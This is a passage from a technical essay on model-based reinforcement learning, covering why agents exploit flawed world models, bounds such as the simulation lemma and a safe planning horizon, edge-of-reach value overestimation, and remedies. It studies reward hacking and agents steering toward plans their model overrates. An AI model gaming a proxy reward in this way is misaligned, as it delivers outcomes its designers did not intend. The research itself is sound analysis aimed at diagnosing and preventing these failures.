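*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the conditions of this theorem. If the list contains only two policies, a second reward must rank them in the same order as the first (equivalent), reverse them (hackable) or tie them (trivial), and there is no other possibility. The same problem arises whenever the policies' frequencies of situations and actions all lie on one line, because a reward that turns one preference into a tie then turns them all into ties. The corrected theorem requires that the frequencies do not all lie on one line, which is easy to meet with three or more policies.

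The corrected guarantee still does not extend to transition models. The counterexample is a task with two situations, s₀ and s₁, which are equally likely at the start. One action earns 1 in s₀ and the other earns 1 in s₁. The list contains three policies:

| Policy | Reward per step in s₀ | Reward per step in s₁ | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action in both | 1 | 1 | 1/(1 − γ) |
| Correct action in s₀ only | 1 | 0 | Between the other two |
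| Wrong action in both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The transitions affect only the middle policy, and they can never move it to first or last place because it has an even chance of starting in either situation. The three policies therefore rank in the same order under every transition model. The guarantee is that a pair of non-equivalent models exists, so it fails for this task, which has no such pair.

An agent in the counterexample would choose the best policy with any transition model, so the counterexample does not describe a task in which exploitation is unavoidable. The paper leaves open which finite lists allow two models to differ in their rankings without an inversion.

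### The cost of a wrong model

Two models can have an inversion too small to matter. How large an inversion can be depends on the size of the model's error and on how far ahead the agent plans. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, connects these quantities. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let ρ be the largest error in the reward for any step, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next situations. The lemma, as Lobel and Parr (2024) state it in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, then limits the error in any policy's value to:

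ρh + δh(h − 1)

The reward error grows linearly with the horizon, because a score that is wrong by 0.01 at every step is wrong by 0.01h over h steps. The transition error grows roughly with the square of the horizon, because a wrong prediction can put the agent in the wrong situation, and every later reward may then be wrong. If both errors are 0.01 per step, the reward error adds up to at most 0.1 at a horizon of 10 and 1 at a horizon of 100, while the transition error adds up to at most 0.9 and 99.

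The last of these limits is almost useless, since no policy can earn more than 100 at that horizon. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof counts the same probability as going astray more than once. They track how much probability the two models still have in common after each step and obtain the exact maximum. When the reward is correct, it is:

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

At a horizon of 100 with δ = 0.01, B is about 50 instead of 99. Lobel and Parr also show that the best policy in the learned model loses at most twice the largest value error when it runs in the real world. In the five-part division of the loss, the two errors behind this bound are term 2, the model's underestimate of the best plan, and term 4, its overestimate of the chosen plan.

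*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a case where the error reaches B. Suppose one button keeps the machine above running, while the other has a probability δ of stopping it for good at each step. The learned model swaps the buttons, so the agent always presses the wrong one. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, the right button earns 11 and the wrong one earns 10. At a horizon of 101, the same mistake reduces the total from 101 to 50.5.

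### The safe horizon

The same paper uses B to calculate how far ahead an agent can plan before large inversions become possible. It calls two models ε-exploitable if one ranks π above π′ by more than ε and the other ranks π′ above π by more than ε. In such a case the two gaps add up to more than 2ε. But their sum also equals the difference between the models' values for π plus their difference for π′, and each of these is at most B. If B is no larger than ε, no such pair of policies exists. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon:

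H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a tolerance of ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 therefore extends the horizon only about ninefold.

That growth is slow partly because the tolerance is fixed. A loss of 1 is about 9 per cent of the highest possible total at 11 steps but 1 per cent at 101. If the designers tolerate inversions of a tenth of the highest possible total, the formula for B gives a horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ), which is about 12 and 1,112 steps for the two model errors.

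| Model error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of a tenth of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

An agent planning within the safe horizon can still lose more than ε. At a horizon of 11 with δ = 0.01, one plan can be worth 11 in reality and 10 in the model, while another is worth 9.1 in reality and just over 10 in the model. The agent chooses the second plan and loses 1.9. The models are not 1-exploitable, because the second plan is worth only slightly more than the first in the learned model. Lobel and Parr's result still limits the loss to 2.

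Actual inversions can be much smaller than the formula allows. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares several pairs of models in a task with three situations and an effective horizon of 10. Each policy in this comparison uses the same action probabilities in every situation, so the policies form a line with no open subset. The largest inversion was 0.66 for two models that differed by 0.81, although the formula allowed 8.79. It was 4.35 for a pair that differed by 0.64, and a pair that differed by 0.14 had no inversion. The size of a model's error therefore poorly predicts whether it reverses any particular choice.

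### Why more transition data leaves the reward wrong

The argument behind the safe horizon also applies to rewards. If the stated and intended rewards differ by at most ρ at any step, inversions larger than ε are impossible up to a horizon of ε/ρ. With a tolerance of ε = 1 and a reward error of ρ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 100 steps, compared with 11 steps for a transition error of 0.01. The two errors are in different units, but over long horizons the worst case grows faster for transition errors than for reward errors.

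Learning about the world can reduce a model error but not a reward error. Each recorded transition is evidence about T, so recording more of them can reduce δ and lengthen the safe horizon. But they contain no information about the difference between R and U, which is why refitting the model changed nothing in case 2.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) makes this separation explicit for agents that learn both a transition model and a reward model, with a bound that has one term for each model's error. The paper assumes that each error falls as a power of the number of samples used to train that model, and derives how to split a fixed budget between the two kinds of sample. The bound held in all 525 test configurations, but the median ratio of the bound to the actual error was about 65. The analysis assumes deterministic transitions.

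Their reward samples come from the true reward, but designers who have written down a faulty R may have no comparable source of samples from U. Extra reward samples also help only with some kinds of error. Timor and colleagues show that random noise with a mean of zero leaves the average direction of a standard training update unchanged, and its remaining effect shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. A systematic bias can shift the direction, and averaging over more rollouts does not remove the shift.

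### Inversions and actual harm

Both theorems about inversions assume finite numbers of situations and actions. They do not cover a robot arm with continuous joint angles and motor commands, although designers might approximate the arm with a finite model.

Even where the theorems apply, an inversion need not affect the plan that the agent chooses. In the lottery example, the model wrongly ranks the lottery above plan B, but the robot still chooses correctly because plan A has the highest predicted value and the highest true value. Simulations by Karwowski and colleagues also support this. Any two rewards that rank policies differently are hackable on the full set of policies, unless one of them is trivial, yet the true reward rose and then fell in only about a fifth of the experiments.

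Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". One reason is that the definition treats the two rewards symmetrically. It counts a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward as evidence of hackability, even if training would never find it. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

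Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than a chosen reference policy. Only the plan the agent would end up with matters, so a harmless inversion among other plans does not make the proxy hackable. The result also depends on the reference. Suppose the stated reward in case 2 passes the correlation test and leads the robot to plan B, and the reference is what the warehouse did before. If it used the dry aisle, the intended value falls from 10 to 4 and the reward is hackable. If it already used plan B, the same reward is not hackable, although the robot still does 6 worse than it could.

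## How can one tell which failure has occurred?

An agent's behaviour alone does not show whether its model is false or its reward is wrong. For any agent that plans with a false model, some other reward would make an agent with an accurate model act the same way in every situation. To tell the two failures apart, an investigator has to read the agent's predictions, change its model or reward, or assume that one of these is already known.

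### How a false belief can act like a different reward

Consider an agent that plans perfectly with its learned model T̂ and stated reward R. Let V̂(s) be the highest total reward that it can expect from situation s onwards, according to its model. The agent scores each action by adding the reward it earns now to the discounted value of the next situation, s′:

Q̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E_T̂[V̂(s′)]

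The subscript on E shows which transition model produces s′. In each situation the agent takes the action with the highest Q̂, and that highest score equals V̂(s). Now define a new reward:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ (E_T̂[V̂(s′)] − E_T[V̂(s′)])

The added term is the amount by which the model inflates the expected value of what follows the action. Suppose a second agent has the reward R′ and the true model T, and values later situations by V̂. Its score for an action is R′(s, a) + γ E_T[V̂(s′)]. The two terms in E_T cancel, which leaves Q̂(s, a). The best score in each situation is therefore still V̂(s), which is the condition the second agent's correct value function must meet. With a discount factor below 1, only one value function meets this condition for a given reward and model, so V̂ is correct. Both agents therefore give every action the same score and make the same choices.

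In case 1, the warehouse robot wrongly expects the goods to survive the wet floor. If we treat the trip as a single action and ignore discounting, plan B earns 15 for speed and leads to broken goods, worth −11. The robot's model predicts intact goods, worth 0, so it overrates the outcome by 11, and R′ for plan B is 15 + 11 = 26. An agent that maximizes R′ and knows the goods will break scores the plan at 26 − 11 = 15, against 10 for the dry aisle, so it takes the wet floor. The bonus of 11 in R′ cancels the breakage, which has the same effect as the reward in case 2, where breakage does not count.

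The two agents agree about the best plan but may rank the others differently. Under R′, a plan's total reward depends on the situations it reaches in the real world, while the first agent evaluates the plan on the situations it reaches in the model. The match is still closer than in the earlier proof that exploitable models yield hackable rewards, which covered only a single pair of policies. The reverse match is not always possible, because some changes to the reward have effects that no transition model can reproduce.

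Reading the scores doesn't reveal which failure has occurred either, since both agents have the same Q̂ for every action in every situation. This matters most for agents that learn by trial and error, because a table of these scores, or a neural network that approximates it, may be the only thing inside them that resembles a prediction.

### Beliefs and preferences in human choices

Economists met the same problem in the study of betting. Suppose a woman holds a ticket that pays £20 if it rains, and the least she would accept in exchange is a ticket that pays £30 if it stays dry. She may think the chance of rain is 60 per cent, since 0.6 × 20 = 0.4 × 30, or she may think it is only 3 in 7 but value money twice as much when it rains. Her choices depend on the probability of each kind of weather multiplied by the value of money in that weather, and both explanations give these two products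 in the same ratio.

*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) deals with people whose preferences depend on the state of the world in this way. It derives probabilities and values together, but only by also requiring that the person's actual preferences be consistent with her preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution. An investigator could ask the woman to suppose that a fair coin decides the weather. If money is worth the same to her in both kinds of weather, she will accept £20, to be paid if it is dry, for her ticket. If money is worth twice as much to her in the rain, she will want £40.

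*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the 1983 system does not guarantee a unique set of probabilities for the person, because the hypothetical distribution is arbitrary. It finds that a system first designed by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. A later note, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), generalises their result. It assumes that the person has one set of preferences over real acts and another over lotteries that specify both the state and the prize, and that the two sets agree within each state.

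The problem is worse when the observer does not know how rational the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a planning procedure and a reward. A false world model would count as part of the planning procedure. Many pairs of planning procedure and reward produce the same behaviour. For example, a planner that minimises the negative of a reward acts exactly like one that maximises the reward. Observing the agent in more environments does not remove the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a reasonable preference for simpler pairs cannot separate the true pair from others that would lead to large losses. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions, not derived from observation alone, about what the agent wants or how it errs.

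In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer a person's false beliefs about how actions affect the world by having the person perform tasks whose goals are already known. Their algorithm looks for a transition model under which the person's actions would be nearly optimal. It could in principle work with unknown goals, but they found that this usually made the person's actual beliefs too difficult to learn.

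Knowing a person's goal is not enough to infer their beliefs either. If the person is observed on only one task, anything they do can be explained by supposing they believe that every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks. In some experiments they also assume that the person's beliefs resemble reality, by restricting the effect the person imagines for each action to effects that some real action could have.

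In a simulated grid world, a standard method for inferring rewards from behaviour could not recover a person's reward when it wrongly assumed that the person's beliefs were true, but learned the reward accurately when it used the person's inferred beliefs. In a study of 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, the inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. Using those beliefs, the software could infer where a player was trying to go and choose the action that would really lead there.

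Some models infer goals and beliefs together, but they also depend on prior assumptions. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes observers who start with probabilities for each possible goal and starting situation, then reweight every combination by how well it predicts the agent's actions. To simplify the calculation, the model assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly, so such an observer would have to explain case 1 by a strange goal.

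### Four tests

A robot's designers wrote its reward, can change its parts, and may be able to read its predictions. They can therefore run four tests in addition to watching what it does.

| Test | Sign of a wrong model | Sign of a wrong reward | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare predicted and realised value | The plan earns less than the model predicted | The plan earns what the model predicted, but the designers object | A prediction to read, and a way to measure the stated reward in the real world |
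| Correct the belief and let the agent replan | The agent switches to a plan that the designers prefer | The agent keeps its plan | A way to change beliefs without changing the reward |
| Replace the learned model or the stated reward, one at a time | The true model corrects the choice | The intended reward corrects the choice | Separate parts, an accurate simulator and a usable version of the intended reward |
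| Have the designers judge the outcome | They agree with the score under the stated reward | They disagree with that score | Designers who can see and evaluate everything that matters |

**Predicted and realised value.** The gap between predicted and realised value is term 4 in the division of the loss, and it is 11 in case 1 and zero in case 2. One trip is enough to measure the gap in these cases because the example leaves out chance. If the score of a trip varied with a standard deviation of 22, the designers would need 16 trips before a gap of 11 was twice the standard error of the average. A small gap does not show that the whole model is right, since the robot whose model wrongly predicted breakage in the dry aisle still received exactly the value it predicted on the wet floor.

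**Correcting the belief.** Refitting the warehouse robot's model was a test of this kind, and it changed the robot's choice only in case 1. But a change of plan does not prove that the false belief caused the harm. In case 3, the correction led the robot to a worse plan. The designers have to check that the new plan is better by their own standard and that they changed only the belief they meant to change. The second check is difficult when the world model is a neural network and is corrected by more training.

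**Replacing one part.** This test can miss both faults when they occur together. Take again the robot whose model predicts no breakage and whose reward ignores breakage:

| | Speed-only reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Model that predicts no breakage** | Wet floor | Wet floor |
| **True model** | Wet floor | Dry aisle |

If replacing the model or the reward function alone changes nothing, a designer might conclude that neither was at fault. Both may be at fault, so the designer needs to test all four combinations of the original and replacement versions.

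Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, found a similar pattern in practice, though both faults they found were in the learned model. They examined why MBPO, Janner and colleagues' algorithm, fails on seven simulated robot tasks. They used single-step rollouts so that errors could not build up over a long simulation. In a task where a humanoid must stand, one network predicted both the next situation and the reward. Because these two targets had very different scales, the network learned to predict rewards close to zero. The agent then underestimated the value of its actions and did not improve.

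Rescaling the targets corrected the predicted rewards, but the agent still did worse than a comparable one with no world model. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil traced the remaining problem to the network's predictions, which were too uncertain because it predicted the change in each situation instead of the next situation. Neither repair alone restored performance, but with both, MBPO outperformed the agent without a world model on five of the seven tasks. The original failure was not model exploitation, because the errors made actions look worse than they were.

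Broken goods look the same in both cases, so the designers have to compare their own rating of the outcome with its score under the stated reward. The two agree in case 1 and differ by 11 in case 2. This test requires no access to the agent's model, but it fails when the designers cannot see the harm. For example, designers who look only at the highway will not notice congestion on the side streets.

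Designers can diagnose much less when a policy has no separable world model. An agent that learned by trial and error in the real environment has no learned transitions to correct or replace. If it keeps estimates of long-run value, designers can compare these with the reward it earns, but a gap may only mean that training went badly. They can still judge the outcome, or retrain the agent with a different reward and see whether its behaviour changes. The problem is milder when a learned model predicts both rewards and transitions, because designers can still find out which output was wrong, though they have to replace each one separately.

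### When the true model makes things worse

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) applied the replacement test to a family of widely used methods and found a failure that came from neither the model nor the reward. The methods are offline, so the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and cannot try anything in the real environment. They fit a world model to the records, then train the agent on short rollouts that start from recorded situations, with a penalty subtracted where the model's predictions seem uncertain. The designers of these methods had attributed the remaining failures to errors in the model.

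If that was right, a perfect model should have helped. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator and kept the rest of the procedure. They tested MOBILE, a leading method, on three simulated robots from the D4RL benchmark. Each robot had three sets of records: "medium" from a moderately good policy, "mixed" from training such a policy, and "medium-expert", which adds expert behaviour. A score of 100 corresponds to an expert. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as a repair.

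| Robot and records | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
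| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

MOBILE collapsed on five of the nine sets of records, lost part of its score on two, and barely changed on the other two. Sims and colleagues say that existing methods "completely fail", which is too strong for HalfCheetah. The result also applies to other methods that rely on uncertainty penalties, because the penalties are all zero when the model is perfect and the methods become identical. Sims and colleagues also tested another such method, MOPO, on one set of Walker2d records, blending the learned and the true model in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the blend became more accurate.

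The replacement therefore changed both the model and the penalty. It showed that the penalty had been preventing some failure other than the one it was meant to prevent, but it did not show what that failure was.

### Values that the agent never checks

The cause was the way these agents estimate what happens after a rollout ends. Rollouts in this experiment lasted one or five steps, although the tasks can last a thousand. To account for the rest, the agent learns a value function Q, a neural network that estimates the total future reward of an action. For each simulated step, training moves the estimate towards a target:

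Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Here r is the reward for the step, and the target includes the agent's own estimate for the next situation, s′. Researchers call this bootstrapping. It works if training also corrects the estimate for s′ at some point, which happens when another simulated step starts from s′.

Suppose each rollout starts from a recorded situation and lasts five steps. If a situation is at least five steps away from every recorded one, the agent can reach it only at the end of a rollout, whatever policy it follows, and so never tries an action there. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. Their estimated values appear in the targets for other situations, but no reward ever corrects them.

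An error at the last step then spreads backwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error passed back four steps keeps 96 per cent of its size. The agent also adjusts its policy to prefer actions with high estimates, so it heads for the states it overrates most. The estimates can grow without limit. Suppose, as a simplification, that the network's estimate for an edge-of-reach state is always 5 per cent above its estimate for the state before it. Each update then multiplies the earlier state's value by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, and adds the reward, so about 600 updates multiply the value by ten billion.

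Sims and colleagues observed growth of this size when they trained agents in the learned model without a penalty, with estimated values passing 10¹⁰. At a discount factor of 0.99, a model would have to predict rewards of about 10⁸ at every step to justify such a value. But the model did not overestimate the average rewards, which were 4.89 for HalfCheetah, 2.37 for Hopper and 3.96 for Walker2d in the rollouts, compared with true rewards of 5.01, 2.44 and 3.96.

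Comparing predicted with realised value would have been misleading here, because an agent that expects 10¹⁰ and earns almost nothing looks like an extreme case of model exploitation. The designers would have to check the rewards that the model supplies separately from the estimate that the agent adds at the end of the rollout.

Sims and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a small artificial task in which an agent moved around a plane. Full episodes lasted 30 steps, but the agent trained on 10-step rollouts that started inside a central square and used the true dynamics. It improved at first, then began to aim for places it had not tried, and finally ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. The agent learned the task when they inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states, which meant correcting only 0.4 per cent of the states it visited in training.

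Nobody knows the correct values in a real task, so RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) trains several value functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in the target instead. The estimates tend to be similar where training has corrected them and to differ at edge-of-reach states, so the lowest estimate there is usually low and the agent has no reason to go there. After Sims and colleagues retuned one setting for the true model, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 with that model on all nine sets of records. With learned models, it roughly matched the best existing methods.

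They also suggest why the older penalties had worked. A learned model is usually least certain far from the recorded data, which is also where edge-of-reach states tend to be. The overlap is only partial, since MOPO's penalty correlated modestly with the disagreement among RAVL's value functions, with coefficients between 0.27 and 0.49 on three datasets.

This failure belongs to term 3 in the five-part division of the loss. When the model is true and the stated reward is the intended one, the other four terms are zero, and the whole loss comes from the agent not finding the plan that scores best in its own model. Some writers describe errors of this kind as a form of reward hacking. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), for example, calls offline reinforcement learning a "proxy-hacking" problem, in which the policy "hacks" the value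 function by steering into regions without data. The value function is a proxy in that the agent maximises it, but rewriting the reward would not fix the error, which is in the agent's estimate of how much of that reward it will collect.

The experiment does not show that model exploitation is rare. Sims and colleagues note that learned models for the main offline benchmarks are very accurate, which leaves little model error for an agent to exploit. Both problems may occur together in other environments, and Sims and colleagues leave open how to balance the remedies.

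### Later work on rollout length

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, accept that edge-of-reach overestimation is a distinct failure but propose a different repair. They use longer rollouts, because the value estimate at the end of an H-step rollout is weighted by γᴴ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 95 per cent after 5 steps, 53 per cent after 64 and 0.6 per cent after 512.

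Their agent, NEUBAY, uses 100 learned models and stops a rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Rollouts typically last between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues shortened them by applying a stricter limit, the average score on 12 D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Value estimates in the failed runs were far too high, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts. These results support the explanation, but they did not repeat the original experiment's swap to true dynamics.

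Rollouts become less accurate as they get longer, because errors in the model build up from step to step. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice of rollout length as a trade-off between errors in the value estimate, which favour long rollouts, and errors in the model, which favour short ones. Its method trains a model to predict the result of a whole sequence of actions at once. Each rollout then needs fewer predictions, so errors have fewer chances to build up, even over more than 100 steps.

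The trade-off suggests that designers who have no true simulator can also test different rollout lengths. If an agent does better with longer rollouts, its value estimates were probably part of the problem. If it does worse, the cause is harder to identify. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) gave agents the environment's own simulator as their model, which rules out accumulated model error, and found that using rollouts improved results slightly at most. In one family of methods, longer rollouts could reduce performance even with this perfect model.

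## When do more data and better world models cure model exploitation?

More data cures model exploitation when it shows what really happens if the agent carries out the plans whose value its model overestimates. An agent that acts in the real world collects this data automatically, because it tries the plans with the highest predicted value. It doesn't try the plans whose value the model underestimates, so those errors can last indefinitely.

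### The correcting loop

Suppose the warehouse robot in case 1 knows all three plans and its model predicts no breakage anywhere. The predicted values are 10 for plan A, 15 for B and 20 for C. The robot tries C, receives −30 and refits its model. If the refitted model still predicts no breakage at walking pace, the robot tries B next and receives 4. It then tries A and receives 10, as predicted. The robot chose C and B because their predicted values were too high, and trying them produced the evidence that those predictions were wrong.

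The loop stops when a plan turns out as well as the model predicted. That plan's real value is then at least as high as the predicted value of every other plan. If no other plan is better than the model predicts, the robot has found the best one. Before that, the robot fails in the real world once for each overrated plan that ranks above the final choice, or fewer times if the model generalises from one failure to the next.

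The condition about underrated plans is needed because the loop doesn't correct underestimates of plans the robot never tries. The earlier robot wrongly expected breakage in the dry aisle, so it took the wet floor and received exactly the value it had predicted. On a hundred more trips, it would collect a hundred accurate records of the wet floor and lose 6 each time, because none of those records would contain any information about the dry aisle. In the five-part division of the loss, the loop reduces term 4, the overestimate of the chosen plan, but not term 2, the underestimate of the best one.

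Chance can create new errors of this kind. If the robot's first trip down the dry aisle happens to go badly and scores 2, the refitted model predicts 2 for plan A, and the robot switches to plan B and stays there. If the first trip had scored 18 by luck, the robot would have repeated it, and the average would have fallen back towards 10. An agent that learns only from its own choices tends to keep its pessimistic errors because it collects less data on plans that started badly.

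To correct these errors, the agent must sometimes try plans that its model ranks low. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested rewarding an agent for reaching situations that its model predicts badly, and Kurutach and colleagues suggested sending it to situations where the predictions of several models differ. Both methods would use real trials on plans that may be as poor as predicted.

### Noise in the learned Doom model

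Ha and Schmidhuber's agent learned to put out fireballs in a simulated version of Doom. They had trained its world model on one batch of random play and did not retrain it on the controller's own games. The controller could also read the model's internal state, which they compare to a game engine's memory, and this access made the model's flaws easier to find.

To remedy this, they added noise by raising the model's temperature. A trick that depends on one precise sequence of predictions then works less often in simulation, so the search gives it a lower score. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game, where random play survived an average of 210 steps.

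| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

The gap nearly vanishes at a temperature of 1.30, but the controller trained at that setting survived 339 fewer steps in the real game than the one trained at 1.15. Too much noise makes the simulation so hard that the controller learns less from it. A small gap between predicted and actual results therefore indicates little exploitation, but the policy may still be poor. The method needed no new training data, but Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by testing controllers in the real game.

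For harder tasks, "World Models" proposes a repeated loop of acting, retraining the model and retraining the controller. Random play provided enough data for Doom, but in a more complicated world an agent can reach some places only after it has acquired some skill, so the first batch of data cannot cover them.

### Keeping the planner away from the errors

Other researchers tried to stop the planner from finding or exploiting the errors. Kurutach and colleagues trained several models on the same data from different random starting points. The models agree where data are plentiful and tend to differ elsewhere, so a plan that exploits one model's error usually does badly in the others. Suppose five models predict breakage of 0, 4, 9, 14 and 20 on the wet floor. A planner that uses only the first gives plan B a score of 15 and chooses it. A planner that averages all five gives it 5.6 and stays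 in the dry aisle. Kurutach and colleagues also tested the policy in each model during training, and stopped optimising when it no longer improved in enough of them. Their comparisons suggested that a single model tends to fail on such tasks. But an ensemble does not protect against an error that all its members share, as when five models trained only on dry floors all predict no breakage.

Janner and colleagues instead used short simulated rollouts, which last only a few steps and start from situations the agent has really visited. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, a 5-step rollout stays correct 95 per cent of the time and a 200-step rollout only 13 per cent. Starting from many recorded situations lets the agent practise late parts of a task without simulating the earlier parts. The agent must then estimate what happens after the rollout ends, and the edge-of-reach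 failure arises in this estimate.

A fixed dataset poses a harder problem, because the correcting loop never runs. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, make the planner cautious instead. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward at every simulated step:

R̃(s, a) = R(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u estimates how unreliable the model is for that situation and action, and λ sets how much this counts. MOReL instead ends the simulated run with a large negative reward when its models disagree by more than a set threshold. If the penalty for the wet floor is 6, plan B's score falls from 15 to 9 and the warehouse robot chooses the dry aisle. But if the floor were harmless, the robot would score 5 less on every trip because of the penalty. The penalty protects against optimistic errors by adding pessimistic ones, and the robot's own trips would not correct these because it would keep avoiding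 the wet floor.

A penalty keeps the agent away from uncertain situations, whereas exploration sends it towards them. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation* (2021) says that most earlier methods used ensembles for only one of these purposes. The paper's method combines both, and penalises simulated samples according to how uncertain the ensemble is about them.

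Planning less far ahead can also help. In 2015, Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis showed that when an agent estimates its model from scarce data, planning with a smaller discount factor than the task's own can produce a better policy. If the discount factor is zero, only the immediate reward counts, so errors in the transition model cannot affect the choice. As the factor rises, more policies can be optimal under some transition model, which gives the planner more ways to overfit noise in its data. The best planning horizon therefore gets longer as the agent collects more data. The safe-horizon theorem supports a similar conclusion, though it concerns the worst case.

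### Which data reduce the error

Nan Jiang later explained why the source of the data matters as much as the amount. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a version of the simulation lemma that takes an average where the earlier version took the worst case:

|J(π; T, R) − J(π; T̂, R)| ≤ h × V_max × (average one-step error along π)

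As before, h is the effective horizon, and V_max is the largest possible total reward. The one-step error is the total difference between the true and predicted probabilities of the next situation. The average is over the situations and actions that the plan actually produces, whereas training reduces the average error over the recorded ones.

The two averages can differ widely. Suppose the wet floor makes up 1 per cent of the robot's records, the one-step error there is 0.1, and the model is perfect everywhere else. The average error over the records is then 0.001. A plan that spends half its time on the wet floor has an average error of 0.05, fifty times as large. More records of the dry aisle would lower the average over the records but leave the plan's average unchanged.

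Including records of the current policy in the data limits this ratio. If they make up 40 per cent of the data, every situation and action appears there at least 0.4 times as often as the policy produces it. The model's average error on the situations and actions the policy produces can then be at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times its average error over the data, whatever the other 60 per cent contain. This guarantee no longer holds once further training changes the policy, and it does not cover a better policy that nobody has tried.

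The lemma also depends on how well the model predicts a single step. Jiang points out that many practical models are deterministic and are trained to minimise the distance between their prediction and the recorded outcome, for example by comparing pixels. That distance can be small even when the predicted situation is impossible. Jiang suggests this as one reason learned models have a poor reputation over long simulations, rather than a special tendency of errors to accumulate.

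### Fresh data from the current policy

Several robotics groups tested these ideas in 2026, using either vision-language-action policies or smaller image-based policies. Vision-language-action policies are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A policy first learns by imitating demonstrations, then improves through reinforcement learning inside a video model that predicts what the cameras will show after each movement. In most of these systems, a separate learned model judges whether the predicted images show success or progress, so some false successes may come from that judge rather than the world model.

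In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the data while holding the amount fixed. They used LIBERO, a conventional simulator of household tasks, in place of the real world. They trained a world model on 1,500 attempts by the initial policy and improved the policy inside it. They then recorded 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, retrained the world model and continued improving the policy. The success rates are averages over two sets of tasks.

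| Data for the world model | Success in LIBERO |
|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 attempts by the initial policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 attempts by the initial policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the initial policy, 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5% |

A thousand extra attempts by the initial policy added 1.7 points, while a thousand by the improved policy added 6.7. This fits the coverage argument, since 40 per cent of the records in the last row are fresh. However, most of the total gain came from the first 1,500 attempts, before any fresh data was added. In the training curves before the update, success inside the world model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. After the update with fresh data, the two moved more closely together.

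On real robots, WoVR raised the success rate from 51.1 to 80.0 per cent on a Franka arm and from 15.5 to 28.9 per cent on a less precise AgileX arm, in 90 trials per arm. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains policies inside a video model, reached 64.5 per cent on the Franka and 18.9 per cent on the AgileX. WoVR differs from WMPO in its video model and its choice of starting points as well as its data, so these trials do not show how much the fresh data contributed.

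### Broader data from robot play

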